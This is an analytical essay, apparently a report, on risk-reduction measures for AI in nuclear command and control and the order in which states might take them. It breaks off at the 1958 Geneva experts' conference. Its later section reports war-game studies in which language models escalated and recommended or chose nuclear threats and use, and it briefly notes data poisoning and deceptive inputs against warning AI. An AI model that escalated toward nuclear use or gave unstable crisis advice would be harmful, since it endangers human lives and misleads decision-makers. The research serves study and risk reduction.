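# The Order of Risk-Reduction Measures for AI in Nuclear Command and Control

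## Nuclear command and control, AI, and four kinds of measure

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and systems that warn a government of attack, support its decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and carry the order to the forces. Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons needs some version of it. Engineers have automated parts of the work since the 1960s, and recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the question of how much further automation should go. States and researchers have proposed four kinds of measure in response: building a shared awareness of the risks, making policies and capabilities more transparent, having rival states cooperate on common problems, and agreeing on limits. Whether one of these has to come before another depends partly on how NC3 works and what AI does in it now.

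### One warning, from sensor to launch order

The American system is the best documented. US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which the president exercises it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) sets out the five functions that the doctrine assigns to command and control. Force management covers training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces, and planning covers writing and revising plans for their use. A warning of attack passes through the other three functions: situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction.

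Suppose a missile leaves its silo on another continent. Satellites detect the heat of its engine, and ground radars track it once it rises above the horizon. Software uses the readings to identify it as a ballistic missile and work out where it is heading, then passes the result to human operators to validate. The software follows rules that its developers wrote. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) calls this rule-based AI and traces its use in NC3 back to the cold war.

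The operators look for reasons to doubt the display, such as failed equipment or a second type of sensor that doesn't show the same thing. On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. Senior officers convened a threat-assessment conference, checked the raw data from satellites and radars, and found no attack. A software simulation of a Soviet strike had got into the live warning display, according to Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*.

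If such a check does not rule out the warning as false, the warning goes to the president, who consults advisers and chooses among options that planners have prepared. Officers turn the choice into an emergency action message, the coded order to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Automated equipment helps transmit the order and aim the missiles.

All of this may have to happen in very little time. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* discusses an article in the journal *Survival* by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. He says that an intercontinental missile takes under 30 minutes to reach its target, and that missiles take less time between neighbours such as India and Pakistan or from a submarine near the coast. He thinks hypersonic weapons and radar evasion could cut the time to decide to three minutes.

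Time pressure is greatest under launch on warning, in which a state fires its retaliatory missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. Both the United States and the Soviet Union developed this posture during the Cold War, and both used automation to get radar data to their leaders sooner. Launch on warning keeps missiles in silos from being destroyed on the ground, but leaders must act on sensor data alone, with no explosion to confirm the attack. A state confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack can wait, and Shanahan points out that in some scenarios leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate.

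### False alarms

A warning system can raise an alarm when there is no attack (a false positive) or miss a real attack (a false negative). With a given set of sensors, operators who demand more evidence before sounding the alarm will have fewer false positives but will miss more real attacks or recognise them late. Better sensors or software can reduce both errors at once, and much of the technical case for AI in early warning is based on the hope of doing so.

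Nuclear attacks are so rare that nearly all alarms will be false with almost any technology. As an illustration, suppose a system never misses an attack and produces one false alarm a year, and the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Over a thousand years it would give about 1,000 false alarms and one true one, so the probability that a given alarm is real is 1/1,001, or roughly 0.1 per cent. If machine learning removed nine of every ten false alarms, the probability would rise to 1/101, still only about 1 per cent. Operators would then face an alarm about once in ten years instead of once a year, and might well trust it more than that probability warrants. In a grave crisis the prior chance of attack is higher, so a given alarm is more likely to be real. The political situation, which sensors do not measure, is therefore part of the evidence.

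The usual illustration is the night of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer supervising the system, cross-checked the available intelligence with his team but could not determine whether the alarm was real. He reported it to his superiors as false because he knew the system's technical limits and reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. The alarm was indeed false, as the satellite had misidentified what it detected. This is Boulanin and colleagues' account. In Orlando's version, as RTVI relays it, Petrov simply took no action.

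Writers on AI return to Petrov because he drew on knowledge about wars that the software lacked. His case is weaker evidence that people in his position are generally reliable, since he was guessing and had nothing to confirm the guess. The American alarms are a better argument for procedure. In June 1980 a single failed computer chip produced reports of a Soviet strike with changing missile counts, and the raw data again showed that the reports were wrong. By then, bomber and land-based missile crews were on alert.

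### Where AI could enter

Most current proposals concern machine learning, in which software derives statistical patterns from training data instead of following written rules. Machine learning is far better than rule-based software at tasks such as classifying images or merging data from different sources, but it is much harder to inspect.

Strategic warning is evidence that an adversary is preparing to attack, as opposed to evidence of missiles already in flight. Analysts assemble it from satellite images, signals and reports of unusual troop movements. Boulanin and colleagues expect machine learning to find correlations in this material and to help commanders predict the deployment or use of nuclear forces. But there have been very few nuclear crises from which a model could learn to make such predictions. Detecting missiles already in flight is a narrower task with better data. *Before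 the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to estimate whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or detect that a sensor has begun to malfunction.

Decision support covers tools that combine information or set out options for commanders. The main hazard is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, especially under stress and time pressure. Large language models, which generate text from patterns in their training data, add a second hazard because their output can be false but worded with complete certainty. An officer who knows that a briefing came from such a model can discount it, but Shanahan worries about leaders who do not know that AI shaped what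 they are reading.

Adaptive targeting means revising targets during a crisis or war as mobile forces move and new intelligence arrives, rather than following plans fixed in advance. Rule-based software already assists with rapid targeting. Machine learning could speed up the tracking of mobile launchers, but this would also make an adversary fear for its retaliatory forces.

The proposals for communications are more modest. Boulanin and colleagues mention stronger protection against cyberattack and jamming, and long-endurance drones that could relay messages if satellites failed. But AI models can also be attacked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists corrupted training data and deceptive inputs among the ways an attacker could distort early-warning analysis.

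None of these uses gives a machine the launch decision, and few specialists want that. Boulanin and colleagues found that nuclear-weapon experts seemed to generally agree that machine learning should stay out of nuclear command and control altogether. The notable exception was a 2019 article in which two Americans called for a fully automated system. The nearest precedent is the Soviet system Perimetr, which Western writers call the Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985 in case an attack killed the leadership. By the best-known account, it checked whether someone had switched it on, whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and whether the link to the General Staff's war room had been lost. If all three were true, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. Those rules needed no machine learning and left the final decision to a person. Russia has reportedly upgraded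 Perimetr, but it is unknown whether the upgrades involve AI.

### What is known of actual use

Governments publish little about NC3, and claims about its use of AI vary with what the writer counts as AI. Rule-based automation is already well established there. The Federation of American Scientists memo states that "simpler forms of AI" already operate in areas such as early-warning sensors, and that decision-support tools may follow as confidence grows. Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures.

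The two statements are compatible only if he had newer techniques in mind, and much depends on the words "directly" and "formal". In the same article he quotes General Anthony Cotton, as commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), telling a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", with AI subordinate to human authority. Cotton's statement is hard to read as a plan to keep machine learning away from nuclear decisions.

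In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written in 2024 about the opportunities and risks of AI in the nuclear chain of command, judged in War on the Rocks that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence and planning in the war against Iran. Work on NC3 cybersecurity continued. Scharre and Depp's view is an informed one from outside the department, and nothing in the more recent record contradicts it. Agahi reported in November 2026 that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, had announced plans to develop a tool that would search combined satellite, radar and other intelligence data for threats.

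For other countries, the public record is thinner and older. SIPRI's 2024 survey gathered signs of interest: an Indian plan for 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites, Russian tests of the autonomous nuclear-armed underwater vehicle Poseidon, and reports that China was using a language model to enhance combat simulations. The survey concluded that none of its examples could accurately be called a fully operational advanced AI capability. It also reported that researchers at Russia's defence ministry saw the opacity and fragility of current models as a major constraint on their use in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the country's land-based nuclear missiles.

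Other accounts give grounds only for suspicion. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* uses government documents, contract records and commanders' statements to argue that AI is coming to the US arsenal through "left of launch" operations, meaning efforts to predict a launch and disable the weapon beforehand. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss where AI is "starting to creep into" command, control and early warning. Contracts show what a government is buying but seldom where in the chain of decision the product ends up, so such evidence can justify a question to the Pentagon but cannot establish deployment.

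The indirect route is much less speculative. Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter systems next to the nuclear ones. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed or could feed into them. An assessment that a model helped to draft for a conventional campaign may therefore reach a nuclear planner with no label showing that AI was involved.

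### Strategic stability

Specialists judge such changes by their effect on strategic stability. The term has many definitions, and Boulanin and colleagues choose a narrow one that combines crisis stability and arms race stability. Crisis stability is the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability is the absence of any incentive to build up nuclear forces. Both depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. While each side has it, striking first brings no advantage and extra warheads add little. A state that begins to doubt its ability to retaliate has reason to raise the alert level of its forces, adopt launch on warning or build more weapons.

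AI could reduce or increase the risk of nuclear war. Earlier and clearer warning gives leaders more time in a crisis, but a false positive could be fatal if it reaches leaders committed to launch on warning. AI may also add to the danger before any state deploys it. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a state may respond in ways that make war more likely if it merely believes that a rival's investment in AI, even non-nuclear AI, will one day threaten its second strike. They do not expect AI alone to trigger nuclear use, and they think geopolitical tension, lack of communication and poor signalling of intentions would matter at least as much. If so, better engineering inside each country can remove only part of the danger, and the rest depends on what rivals know about one another and what they can agree on.

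### The four kinds of measure

Awareness is an understanding of how AI could affect nuclear risk, first within a state and then shared between states. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) describes an example within only one state, in which researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, went to STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in the summer of 2026 to discuss their emerging findings on AI in NC3 with practitioners.

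Transparency is the deliberate disclosure of policy, doctrine, activities or capabilities to other states. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged in a UN working paper to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. As Shanahan observes, the passage never mentions AI, so other states, such as Russia and China, have to infer the three governments' policy on AI.

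Cooperation is work that rivals do together. For example, Boulanin and colleagues propose that states share information on how to test and verify AI systems, arguing that nuclear-armed states have a common interest in solving AI safety and security problems.

An agreed limit is a commitment shared by two or more states not to use AI in a stated way, whether or not it is legally binding. The leading example is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is non-binding, and states still differ on which functions human control covers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that would turn the principle into operational safeguards.

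This grouping comes from Boulanin and colleagues, whose study concluded a two-year SIPRI project that included workshops in Europe, East Asia, South Asia and the United States. They recommend that states and experts raise awareness and "get the risk picture right", increase transparency on AI, resolve the challenges of AI collaboratively while exploring uses that benefit everyone, and discuss and agree on concrete limits in the nuclear sphere. The categories overlap a little. The executive summary pairs transparency with confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion or misunderstanding without reducing forces. The concluding chapter puts some of these measures under transparency, such as publishing a national AI strategy, and others under collaboration, such as joint problem-solving.

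The text is less clear about the order of the measures than its numbered-looking list suggests. The executive summary says that states should take them "sequentially or simultaneously". The conclusions say "sequentially or in parallel" and describe the four as mutually reinforcing, which would be an odd way to describe a strict sequence. But the same paragraph recommends a "step-by-step approach", and two later phrases also suggest an order. One calls a common vocabulary and an equal sense of the danger on all sides "a prerequisite" for collaborative risk-reduction measures. The other calls agreement on limits "a final step", whereas the executive summary calls it only "a final possible measure". SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, the press release that accompanied the study, lists collaboration and limits together without ordering them.

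"Prerequisite" is the strongest of these words, but it applies only to what states do together. A government can publish its policy on AI in nuclear forces, or test its own warning software more rigorously, without sharing a vocabulary with anyone, and the study lists many measures that a state could take alone. "Final step" could mean last in time or last on the list. The recommendations contain no reason why limits should wait, and no claim that transparency has to come before cooperation or that either has to come before a limit.

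## What it means for one measure to come before another

Words such as "prerequisite" and "final step" are ambiguous. Someone who puts measure A before measure B may mean that states cannot achieve B without A, that A makes B more likely, that A deserves scarce diplomatic effort first, or that doing B early would damage A. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the others. Each view also requires different evidence, so a case that refutes one may be irrelevant to another.

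### Preconditions

Measure A is a precondition of measure B if states cannot achieve B without A. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russia has called any conversation about AI governance frameworks premature because states lack a common understanding. The paper's own claim is weaker. It says the absence of shared understanding "continues to hinder" norms and standards, and something can hinder an agreement without preventing it. A government that wants no limits can use the stronger claim, that common understanding is a precondition, to put off talks, since it can always call the existing understanding insufficient. The claim may still be true, but this is a reason to ask for evidence.

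*Chapter 2 Theory*, part of a handbook on testing for necessary conditions, suggests checking a claim that A is necessary for B by asking whether anyone can imagine B without A. One real case of B without A refutes the claim if it allows no exceptions. If exceptions are rare, its defender may narrow the claim. The handbook's example is "understanding English is necessary for reading this book", which is false for people with a translation but true for readers of the original. Similarly, someone who learns that rivals agreed to a limit without prior transparency could say that transparency must come first only for limits on software. That is fair if there is a separate reason to treat software differently. Without one, the defender can narrow the claim after every counterexample and never has to give it up.

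Another question in the handbook is why nothing else could make up for the missing condition. For example, a state that can photograph its rival's missile silos from orbit may not need the rival to disclose them.

Even if every detailed limit in history came with transparency, that would not show that the transparency came first. The agreements may have created the transparency by obliging the parties to exchange data, in which case the limits came first.

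A strict sequence from awareness through transparency and cooperation to limits implies that each measure is a precondition for the next. Each of these three claims needs its own support, and together they may still not show that limits require transparency, because they may involve different degrees of cooperation. For example, close cooperation might require a lot of transparency, while a simple limit requires only a little cooperation, which rivals could manage with no transparency.

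### Better odds

A single exception does not refute the claim that A makes B more likely. To refute it, a critic has to compare how often B happens with and without A.

Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, shows how easily scholars confuse the two tests. Theda Skocpol had linked foreign threats to the social revolutions in France, Russia and China, and Barbara Geddes disputed the link with her own data. Sekhon argues that Geddes's evidence is compelling only if Skocpol meant that a threat is necessary or sufficient for revolution. If Skocpol meant that a threat makes revolution more likely, Geddes's data support her claim.

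In an invented example, rivals hold twenty arms control negotiations. In ten of them, both sides had already published their policies, and six of those produced a limit. In the other ten, neither side had published anything, and two produced a limit. Transparency is therefore not a precondition for a limit in this example, but the success rate of 60 per cent with it, against 20 per cent without it, still suggests that it helps.

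It only suggests this, because governments on good terms may be readier both to publish and to agree. Sekhon insists on asking whether the same rivals would have been less likely to agree if they had published nothing. He also warns about measurement errors. If two governments exchanged information privately and historians missed it, their agreement would look like a limit reached without transparency, and a critic would wrongly count it against the precondition claim.

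There are almost no agreements on AI in nuclear command, so evidence about their odds of success has to come mostly from older arms control, which dealt with weapons that are easier to see than software.

### Where to spend effort first

Leaders and diplomats have limited time, so governments have to choose which measures to attempt next. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes "a year of grinding diplomacy" behind the one-sentence US–China pledge of 2024 on human control, and as of May 2026 there had been no follow-on talks.

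*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that because AI arms control is difficult, the time for it "may not be now", and turns to confidence-building measures instead. This is best read as advice about where to direct effort. It can be sound even if limits are possible today, as long as the same work would achieve more elsewhere. Refuting it would require showing that work on limits would reduce risk more.

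Su and colleagues reason in the same way but reach a different order. They recommend starting with a concrete, easily achievable goal, such as an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. No state is thought to operate such a system yet, so states would give up little by accepting a ban now. They also place cooperation before transparency, suggesting that confidence-building could begin with better crisis hotlines and that national declarations on AI policy could build on these.

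Small differences in the estimates can change such judgements. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction, about the risk that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert estimated that a secure communications network among the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut this risk by 25 per cent, and that failsafe reviews, in which each state examines how its weapons might be used by accident or in error, would cut it by 20 per cent. The network should therefore come first if the measures are ranked only by their effect.

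Williams and colleagues also asked how much $500 million for a non-profit promoting each policy would raise its chances. The median expert estimated a rise from 15 to 25 per cent for the network and from 15 to 30 per cent for the reviews. Multiplying each gain by the policy's effect gives an expected cut in risk of 2.5 per cent for money spent on the network and 3 per cent for money spent on the reviews, so the reviews now come first. The superforecasters' medians put the network first again, with 1.2 per cent against 0.3 per cent for the reviews. Medians from separate questions don't strictly multiply, and money is not the same as diplomatic attention. Still, two well-informed groups can agree on what is possible and disagree about what to do first.

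### Early measures that do damage

Sometimes people object to an early measure because it would make another one harder. Shanahan welcomes the consensus on human control but thinks it "overshadows" a less understood danger, that AI throughout the command system will give leaders false confidence in their information. If he is right, an early limit on AI has set back awareness of that danger, because officials who have promised to keep humans in charge may think the problem is solved.

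The worry is justified only if governments investigate the risks less after making such a promise than they would have without it. There is a little evidence that they don't. Three years after Britain joined the 2022 pledge on human control, its defence ministry responded to a question about AI in NC3 by saying that research on the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. So a pledge need not end research, though nobody can say how much there would have been without it.

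Su and colleagues report another objection from officials of states without nuclear weapons, who have said in closed meetings that stressing human control may legitimise human decisions to use these weapons. Similar resistance led the United States to leave the principle of human control out of a 2023 political declaration on military AI when it sought other states' backing. These officials fear that the pledge would weaken the case against nuclear weapons themselves. They could oppose it at any point in a sequence, so their objection is not really about order.

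Early transparency can do damage too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about a race to build superintelligent AI, discusses Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough of a state's arming to show that it is complying, "but not so much as to threaten its security". A government that explained how its warning software classifies missiles might teach a rival how to deceive it. If that happened, the government would probably disclose less afterward, and later talks on limits would suffer.

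### Crude and detailed versions

Splitting each measure into a crude version and a detailed one resolves much of the disagreement about order. Two presidents can agree on a crude limit, such as "humans will decide on nuclear use," without revealing anything about their warning systems. A detailed limit might bar machine learning from certain steps in identifying a missile, or require officers to check raw sensor data before passing on an alarm. The parties would need common definitions and some knowledge of each other's procedures to agree on a limit like that.

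In War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp call the 2024 pledge "a valuable first step", whereas Boulanin and colleagues had called agreement on limits "a final step". Both can be right if the pledge is crude and the final agreement is detailed. *Chapter 2 Theory* distinguishes necessity "in kind" from necessity "in degree". Here, the claim in kind would be that limits need transparency, and the claim in degree would be that a given level of detail in a limit needs a given level of transparency. The pledge is evidence against the claim in kind, because the two governments had disclosed so little, but it has no bearing on the claim in degree.

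The transparency a limit needs also depends on what it covers. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that the harder it is to tell a permitted technology from a forbidden one, the more an inspector has to see. Even a simple ban can become detailed when it has to prevent evasion. Su and colleagues warn that a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons might have to cover every platform that can carry both conventional and nuclear arms, because a state could otherwise classify its system as conventional.

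Awareness and cooperation can likewise be divided into stages. Leaders can acknowledge that AI carries risks long before their experts agree on which features of a system are destabilising, and rivals can set up a hotline with far less cooperation than joint testing requires. States might therefore begin with crude versions of several measures and add detail to each as progress on the others allows.

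### A toy calculation

Numbers make the trade-off between working in sequence and working in parallel easier to see, but they have to be invented. Nobody has quantified what the four measures would achieve, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" in numerical estimates of escalation risk.

This example assumes a period of ten years and counts the risk in a year with no measures in place as one baseline risk-year. Awareness, transparency and cooperation each remove 10 per cent of the baseline risk in every year after states complete them, and limits remove 40 per cent. Each measure takes two years to complete. If states take the measures strictly in order and all four succeed, the result is as follows.

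| Measure | Completed at end of year | Yearly risk removed | Years in effect | Baseline risk-years removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 2 | 10% | 8 | 0.8 |
| Transparency | 4 | 10% | 6 | 0.6 |
| Cooperation | 6 | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Limits | 8 | 40% | 2 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | | 2.6 |

Now suppose that states begin all four at once. Awareness is still certain to succeed, but each of the others succeeds only with probability p, because states attempt it without the earlier steps. Each measure that succeeds is in effect for eight years. Awareness removes 0.8, and the other three together remove 60 per cent of yearly risk for eight years, or 4.8, if all three succeed. The expected total is 0.8 + 4.8p, which is more than 2.6 when p is above 0.375.

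Diplomats working on four things at once may do each more slowly. If each takes four years, only six years of benefit remain. The expected total falls to 0.6 + 3.6p, and parallel work is better only when p exceeds about 0.56.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that each measure takes two years. In Williams and colleagues' list of nuclear agreements, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty was signed and entered into force in 1972, but the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, did not enter into force until 1990. If each measure took three years under either plan, the strict sequence would not reach limits until year 12. It would remove only 1.2 baseline risk-years, and parallel work would be better whenever p exceeded about 0.12.

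For real policies, p may be low. Williams and colleagues' experts put the median chance of implementation at 15 to 20 per cent for the three policies they thought most effective, and the superforecasters put it at 7 to 10 per cent. These figures concern nuclear risk in general, and they are well below 0.375. They do not establish that a sequence is better, because the calculation assumes that every stage of the sequence succeeds. If p is 0.2 and a failed stage ends the sequence, each stage after awareness would need about a 73 per cent chance of success for the sequence to match parallel work, or about 51 per cent if parallel tracks took four years. The case for a strict order therefore depends on how much the early steps improve the odds of the later ones.

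Adding up the percentages is also a simplification. The experts' median estimates for six policies, taken separately, add up to a 94 per cent cut in risk, but their median estimate for all six together was 50 per cent. In the toy case, though, the threshold falls only from 0.375 to about 0.35 if each measure instead removes its percentage of the remaining risk and the tracks succeed or fail independently.

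The model also leaves out retries. A negotiation that failed in year 2 could start again with eight years left, which would favour parallel work. On the other hand, if premature talks on limits failed, governments might be less willing to disclose anything afterwards, which would favour waiting. The model also assumes that states comply with a limit once it is completed. A limit that one party secretly breaks removes less than its 40 per cent, and could even add to the danger if the other side has relaxed its precautions.

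## Awareness as a first step

Boulanin and colleagues list awareness first. It is the easiest of the four measures to accept, because understanding a risk doesn't commit a government to anything. Whether awareness has to come before the other measures depends on who needs to understand what.

### Three kinds of understanding

Awareness within a government means that the officials who buy, operate and rely on a system know how it can fail. A government can build this awareness without a rival's cooperation, but even a country with excellent engineers can lack it. The Federation of American Scientists memo points out that the Nuclear Weapons Council, where Pentagon and Energy Department officials settle the requirements for American nuclear forces, has too few members who specialise in AI. It proposes adding two Pentagon bodies that do, the research agency DARPA and the Chief Digital and Artificial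 Intelligence Office.

Awareness is shared when rivals recognise the same danger and each knows that the other does. When Biden and Xi made their 2024 statement on human control, they also stressed the need to consider the risks carefully, but they did not say which risks, and governments worry about different ones. According to Su and colleagues, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers. Much Western writing since the Petrov incident has been about false alarms. A government that fears missing a stealthy attack may make its warning system more sensitive, which will make a rival that worries about false alarms feel less safe.

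Rivals can fear the same thing without agreeing on definitions. According to Su and colleagues, "NC3" in China refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems, while the American term covers a much larger set of infrastructure. A ban on some use of AI "in NC3" would therefore cover different equipment in the two countries. Similarly, the US defence and state departments tend to use "launch under attack" for the American version of what outsiders often call "launch on warning", although the missiles would leave before any enemy warhead exploded. If a treaty set rules for states with a launch-on-warning posture, Washington could say that it did not have one.

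### The argument for starting here

Advocates of starting with awareness argue that states cannot limit an activity unless they can describe it and recognise it when it occurs. If the parties to an agreement understand its words differently, each will follow its own interpretation and may later accuse the other of cheating. This is a real danger because states already mean different things by "human control".

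They might also limit the wrong thing. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, show how much there is to describe. They assume that nuclear war would most likely grow out of a regional conventional war, and they identify five decisions that a leader might face on the way, from whether to send a nuclear signal to whether to escalate to all-out war. At each one, new technology could affect six things:

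- how well the leader can assess the situation
- how well the leader can deliberate
- how well the leader can manage the forces
- the apparent benefits of an option
- its risk of escalation
- its practical feasibility

That makes 30 separate effects, each of which could be good or bad. The same combination of technologies might encourage nuclear use at one decision and restraint at another, so the claim that "AI increases nuclear risk" is much too coarse to support a detailed rule.

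A crude rule like the 2024 pledge needs far less preparation. Even for a detailed rule, negotiators can work out the definitions during the talks, when each side also learns what it would have to give up under a given wording.

### What an alarm is worth

Some of what officials need to understand, such as how little an alarm proves when attacks are so rare, is neither secret nor specific to one country. The earlier illustration assumed a warning system that never misses an attack. In a more detailed invented example, the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours without an attack. The chance that an attack is under way in any given hour is one in a million. The system has just raised an alarm, and an officer has to judge whether an attack is under way.

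Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm about once every 10,000 hours. If an attack occurs once every million hours, then over 100 million hours the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,099 alarms, or about 1 per cent, would be real. An officer responding to an alarm needs this figure, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack, rather than the 99 per cent chance that an attack triggers an alarm.

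The table shows what happens when one feature of the example changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change to the invented example | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| The system raises a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| A crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| A second, fully independent system of the same quality also raises an alarm | 99% |
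| A second system also raises an alarm, but one in ten of the first system's false alarms sets it off too | 9% |

Better detection barely changes how much the officer should trust an alarm, though it matters greatly to a government that fears missing an attack. Confirmation helps greatly if it is independent. Two models trained on the same data may make the same mistake, and a single model that merges satellite and radar readings before anyone sees them separately may make one mistake that affects both. In the example, modest shared error cuts the value of confirmation from 99 per cent to 9 per cent.

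The crisis row also shows the danger of misjudging the chance of an attack. Nobody can measure that chance for a given hour, so officials have to estimate it, perhaps from intelligence that AI helped to prepare. If they believe it is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in a million, they will be 91 per cent confident in an alarm that has a 1 per cent chance of being real.

This gives the awareness-first argument some support. Negotiators who had not done the calculation might require warning software to be "99 per cent accurate", which would achieve almost nothing, instead of asking for independent confirmation by a different kind of sensor. But each government can do the calculation alone in an afternoon, so it is no reason to put off talks for years.

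### Language models in war games

No one can use arithmetic to predict how a language model will behave when asked for advice in a crisis. Su and colleagues think the question matters because there are too few past nuclear crises to learn from, which pushes developers towards general language models.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early experiment in which language models that are now long out of date acted for invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some fell into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use, and the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

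In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and saw descriptions of the options but not the severity numbers Payne had assigned to them. Occasionally, a simulated accident made a nuclear-level action more severe than the model had intended. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

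Payne uses the figure of 95 per cent for two measures, and news reports have attached it to different things. One measure is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which could be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The other is the share of games with "tactical nuclear use", which he defines as any action scoring 450 or more on his scale. Both can be correct, since 20 games out of 21 is 95 per cent. But two of the options above 450, at 850 and 950, are threats of a strategic strike, so a model could reach the "use" band without detonating anything.

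Claude reached 450 in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice a simulated accident pushed GPT-5.2 there from a less severe choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 changed the most with circumstances, reaching 450 in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

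The game's rules explain some of this. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and territory decided the winner. In one scenario, both players' instructions stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. These conditions gave players good reason to escalate, so the results reflect both the models' tendencies and the game's incentives. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding, that the effects of the deadlines cannot be fully separated from those of the different scenarios they came with, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested.

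Jensen and colleagues tested eight models without an opponent or a score. They asked each model to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, with real countries in the decision-maker's role, and repeated every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of responses that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these responses recommended threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in only 1.9 per cent of responses.

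This seems to contradict Payne partly because he counted games and they counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If a model chose nuclear use in 1.9 per cent of its decisions, independently each time, about 45 per cent of games that long would include it at least once. The rest of the gap could come from Payne's scoring rule, the presence of an opponent, his broader definition of use and the different models.

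Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for a government may be how unstable the answers were. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, so an official who asks the same question twice may get different recommendations. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models also chose them more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. The questions were multiple choice with no correct answers, so the benchmark cannot establish which recommendations were bad. Neither experiment put a human adviser between the model and the decision, though a model would most plausibly influence a decision through such an adviser.

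These experiments support building awareness within a government, because officials who had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have judged it restrained. The case for waiting until rivals agree on what AI does in a crisis is weaker, since developers replace models faster than diplomats reach agreement. Repeating each question, varying the country and testing under time pressure will stay useful for longer than findings about a particular model.

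### The Geneva experts of 1958

Rivals have tried studying a problem together before negotiating a limit. By early 1958, fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed the public in many countries, and Washington and Moscow were both considering a halt to testing. They disagreed about whether anyone could detect cheating. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that technical experts study this question, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted. Scientists from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries met at the Conference of Experts in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August.

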